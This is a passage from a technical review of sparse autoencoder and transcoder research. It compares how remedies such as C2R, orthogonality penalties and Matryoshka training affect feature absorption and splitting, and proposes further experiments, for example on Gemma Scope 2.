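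Jin and colleagues write that C2R had the least absorption over the five runs, but the Matryoshka SAEs clearly had less. They argue more convincingly that C2R achieves most of the reduction in absorption without the accuracy loss of the Matryoshka SAEs. That loss is small, however, and C2R doesn't always avoid it. On Qwen3-8B, C2R's KL score fell by almost as much as the Matryoshka SAE's.

C2R had little discernible effect on splitting. At the chosen strength, the score fell from 1.12 to 1.08, which across 26 letters is a drop from 29 latents to 28. Stronger and weaker settings showed no consistent trend. In an ordinary TopK SAE, which had more splitting to begin with, C2R reduced the total from 35 latents to 28.

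Jin and colleagues present C2R as a regulariser for any SAE architecture, and it also reduced absorption when they added it to TopK, OrtSAE and an SAE with signed activations. They didn't try it on transcoders, where both C2R and the orthogonality penalty may have a drawback. SAE latents with nearly the same decoder direction are probably redundant, since they reconstruct nearly the same thing, but two transcoder latents can properly write the same output in response to quite different inputs. A penalty on similar decoders could merge these latents or push their outputs apart. Comparing encoders instead wouldn't solve this, because the encoder directions of an absorbing pair ($w_1 - w_2$ and $w_2$) have a negative cosine similarity, which C2R treats as zero.

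### Matryoshka transcoders so far

A limited search found no absorption score for any transcoder or crosscoder trained with a remedy, so nobody appears to have tested whether the remedies reduce absorption in these models as they do in SAEs. Two experiments compare ordinary and Matryoshka versions of both SAEs and transcoders, but on measures other than absorption.

Tang, Sinha and Liu (2025), in *How does My Model Fail?*, used a classifier that detects physically impossible content, such as distorted hands, in generated images. Their transcoders had up to 2,048 latents and predicted the 256 hidden activations of the classifier's final part from that part's input. They counted a latent as relevant if at least 95 per cent of the images that activated it contained an error. The table gives the percentage of relevant latents.

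| | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.5 | 12.7 |
| Matryoshka | 9.9 | 16.0 |

The Matryoshka loss added about 3.3 points for both SAEs and transcoders, and the transcoder objective added about 6 points with or without it. When a language model judged the latents' descriptions instead, Matryoshka training raised the transcoder's score from 11.5 to 13.0 per cent but slightly lowered the SAE's. The paper gives no error bars for either measure.

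These figures don't indicate how much absorption occurs. The first measure is the percentage of a latent's activating images that contain errors, whereas absorption concerns images that should activate the latent but don't. A latent for distorted hands that misses half of all distorted hands could still score 100 per cent. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure absorption, which they consider much harder to measure for images than for text.

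The other experiment used the artificial language model with known neurons. *Sparse Transformer* reports that SAE decoders matched the true output directions with an average cosine similarity between 0.365 and 0.469 in every configuration, including Matryoshka. The ordinary TopK SAE reached 0.465, so the Matryoshka loss did little or nothing to close the gap with transcoders, whose similarity was at least 1.5 times that of SAEs in every configuration. The true units in this model are the neurons of a single layer, which may have little hierarchy for nested dictionaries to preserve.

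Shabalin and Piotrowski's word-pair test is more encouraging, because the Matryoshka transcoder did far better than the plain TopK one. Reducing missed cases is closer to the goal of an absorption remedy, but the test checked only the example that activated each latent most strongly.

### Whether further repair is worthwhile

Paulo and colleagues expect better training methods to help transcoders as well as SAEs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly argues that researchers should add further methods to reduce redundancy and make latents more stable, because Matryoshka training leaves some faults in place.

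McDougall and colleagues are "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures" than about using existing tools for large-scale circuit analysis and practical tasks such as debugging strange behaviour. Google DeepMind likewise says it has given fundamental work on SAEs a lower priority. This is a judgement about where to spend effort, and the same team still considered the Matryoshka loss worth including.

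The disagreement is largely about whether lower absorption makes dictionaries more useful. Some evidence suggests that it does for SAEs. Jin and colleagues tested how well researchers can remove a misleading correlation from a classifier by deleting latents. The score was 0.035 for BatchTopK, 0.086 with the orthogonality penalty, 0.105 with C2R and 0.117 for Matryoshka. Their absorption scores improve in the same order. The remedies also change other properties of the dictionary, so lower absorption may not be the cause of the higher scores.

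For transcoders, the first step is to compare their absorption with that of SAEs, which would take less work than designing another remedy. Gemma Scope 2 already contains transcoders and MLP-output SAEs for the same layers, with similar widths and L0 values, and researchers could score both with a probe on the MLP output. They would need to test many layers, because the absorption scores of Paulo and colleagues' skip transcoders ranged from 19 to 53 per cent across four layers of Gemma 2 2B. To measure what the Matryoshka loss contributes, they would also need to train matching transcoders without it.
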